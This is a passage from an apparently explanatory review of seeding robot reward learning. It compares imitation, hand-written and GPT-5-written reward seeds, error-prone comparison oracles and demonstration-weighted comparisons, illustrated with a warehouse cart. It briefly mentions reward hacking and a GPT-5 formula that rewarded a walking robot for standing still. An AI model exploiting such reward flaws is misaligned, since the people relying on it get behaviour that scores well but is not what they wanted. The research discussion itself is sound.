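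The derivation behind the method treats the seed as a best guess and keeps the final reward near it by penalizing the square of the correction. Enough comparisons would outweigh that penalty, as they can outweigh the starting belief in DemPref. In practice, the method replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the correction, which no number of comparisons can override. The researchers reduce the risk by rescaling seeds whose scores vary too widely, but a large gap between the scores of two particular situations can remain.

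Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also add a learned correction to an existing reward, but their loss favours corrections to steps that the original reward scored too high. This makes it better suited to reward hacking than to the operator's habit, which leaves the short aisle's score too low.

### How much of the seed's bias remained

Cao and colleagues compared imitation seeds with hand-written seeds and seeds written by GPT-5. The hand-written seeds used simple distances, such as how far the robot's hand was from an object and how far the object was from its goal. GPT-5 wrote its seeds from a description of the task and its code. All three kinds beat PEBBLE without a seed, but the imitation seeds did slightly worse than the others in manipulation tasks where the agent knew the objects' exact positions. The researchers attribute this to bias from incomplete demonstrations.

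When the agent worked from camera images, the imitation seed did best and came close to an agent trained on the true reward. But its agent also received the part of the AIRL network that had learned to interpret images. When the other methods received the same part, the hand-written and GPT-5 seeds overtook the imitation seed, though it still learned quickly. Much of its lead therefore came from better image interpretation rather than better information about what people want.

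The differences between seeds were larger when the synthetic oracle made mistakes. The table shows success rates on Button-press. In the first results column, the oracle chose at random according to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it erred mainly on close comparisons. In the other two columns, it answered a fixed share of questions wrongly, regardless of how obvious the answer was.

| Seed | Errors mainly on close calls | 10% of answers wrong | 15% of answers wrong |
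|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |
| Hand-written | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |

The imitation seed was much better than no seed, but with 10% of answers wrong it succeeded less than half as often as the hand-written one. It also did poorly when comparisons were scarce. The researchers attribute this to demonstrations covering only some situations, which leaves the agent dependent on comparisons elsewhere. A distance formula gives some guidance in every situation.

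For the warehouse cart, a similar formula could reward getting closer to the packing desk. This would avoid copying the operator's habits but also lose his caution, and the straight line to the desk might run through the glassware. Formulas also have their own biases. The one GPT-5 wrote for a walking robot gave it half the maximum reward for standing still at the right height.

Cao and colleagues also tested a completely wrong seed by reversing the sign of the hand-written formula. The agent still reached 100% success on Button-press. On Door-unlock, comparisons also reduced the harm from this seed, but the agent learned more slowly than PEBBLE did with no seed.

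This test provides less evidence than it seems to that the correction network can fix demonstrators' habits. The network receives the seed's score as an input, so it can learn one rule that works everywhere, that a low seed score is a good sign. But a habit is wrong only in some places. The operator's recordings are right about the glass and wrong about the short aisle, so reversing every score would make the cart steer toward the glass. The network has to learn about the aisle separately, from comparisons that include it.

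The reversed seed also controlled the agent's behaviour at first. On Button-press, it supplied most of the total reward for about the first 30,000 training steps. A cart making 15 decisions a second would pursue the opposite of what people wanted for 33 minutes before reaching that point.

The paper's most realistic tests used only hand-written seeds. Five volunteers gave 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the seeded agent learned faster than PEBBLE. The volunteers could see each clip's true total reward, which may have influenced their judgements. In another test, the researchers trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical arm. After 600,000 training steps, the seeded policy succeeded in 85% of attempts to pick up a cube and carry it to a goal, while PEBBLE's policy never succeeded. Neither test involved a human demonstrator, so they couldn't show whether a demonstrator's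 habits persist after the switch to preference learning.

### The exploration behind the seed

Cao and colleagues recorded the demonstrations for the imitation seed from an agent trained on the true reward, not from people. Such an agent may have quirks, but not human ones such as nervousness near glassware or a route learned from a colleague. The bias they observed came mostly from what the recordings left out. Human demonstrations might contain habits and mistakes as well as those gaps.

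Turning the recordings into a reward also required a lot of exploration. AIRL has to compare the demonstrator with an agent acting in the environment, and this took a million steps, twice the 500,000 over which the researchers normally collected comparisons for Button-press. A cart would need more than 18 hours to complete a million steps. Because the AIRL agent begins without knowing how to do the task, the seed moves much of the dangerous early exploration to an earlier stage that the learning curves leave out.

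By the end of that stage, the AIRL agent succeeded in every evaluation, but the researchers kept only its reward function and trained a new policy from scratch. This is a sensible way to test a reward function in a simulator, but in a warehouse it would mean replacing a cart that could already do the job with an untrained one, running beside the shelf. Keeping both the trained policy and the reward function would be safer, as long as the managers still let the cart explore enough to find the short aisle.

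Hand-written seeds avoid the million steps and let Cao and colleagues leave out PEBBLE's warm-up. That should reduce early harm, but the new policy still starts untrained, and they measured success and reward, not collisions.

### Using a demonstration to decide which steps matter

Gao and colleagues avoid the handover by using demonstrations and comparisons at the same time. Since a comparison doesn't reveal which steps of a clip mattered, their method assumes that the important ones are those most like a demonstration. It gives step $t$ of a clip the weight

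$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{-d_k/\tau}}$$

where $d_t$ is the distance from that step to the nearest demonstrated one, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour close matches. The Bradley–Terry model then compares weighted totals. With one demonstration and 100 comparisons from stored recordings, success at closing a box rose from 1.6% to 46.8%. With 200 comparisons from real people, it was 56.4%.

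This method never requires the demonstration to be preferred in a comparison, so it doesn't directly mark unfamiliar behaviour as bad. But it could make the reward model slow to learn about dangers that the demonstrator avoided. Suppose that in a two-step clip, the cart passes the junction exactly as the operator did, at a distance of 0 from the demonstration, then scrapes the shelf in the short aisle, at a distance of 2. With $\tau$ at 0.7, the best setting in the tests, the junction gets 95% of the weight and the scrape gets 5%. If a person rejects the clip because of the scrape, the update mostly lowers the junction's score. The managers could reduce this error by recording some careful driving close to the glass, so that the steps just before a collision would also resemble a demonstration.
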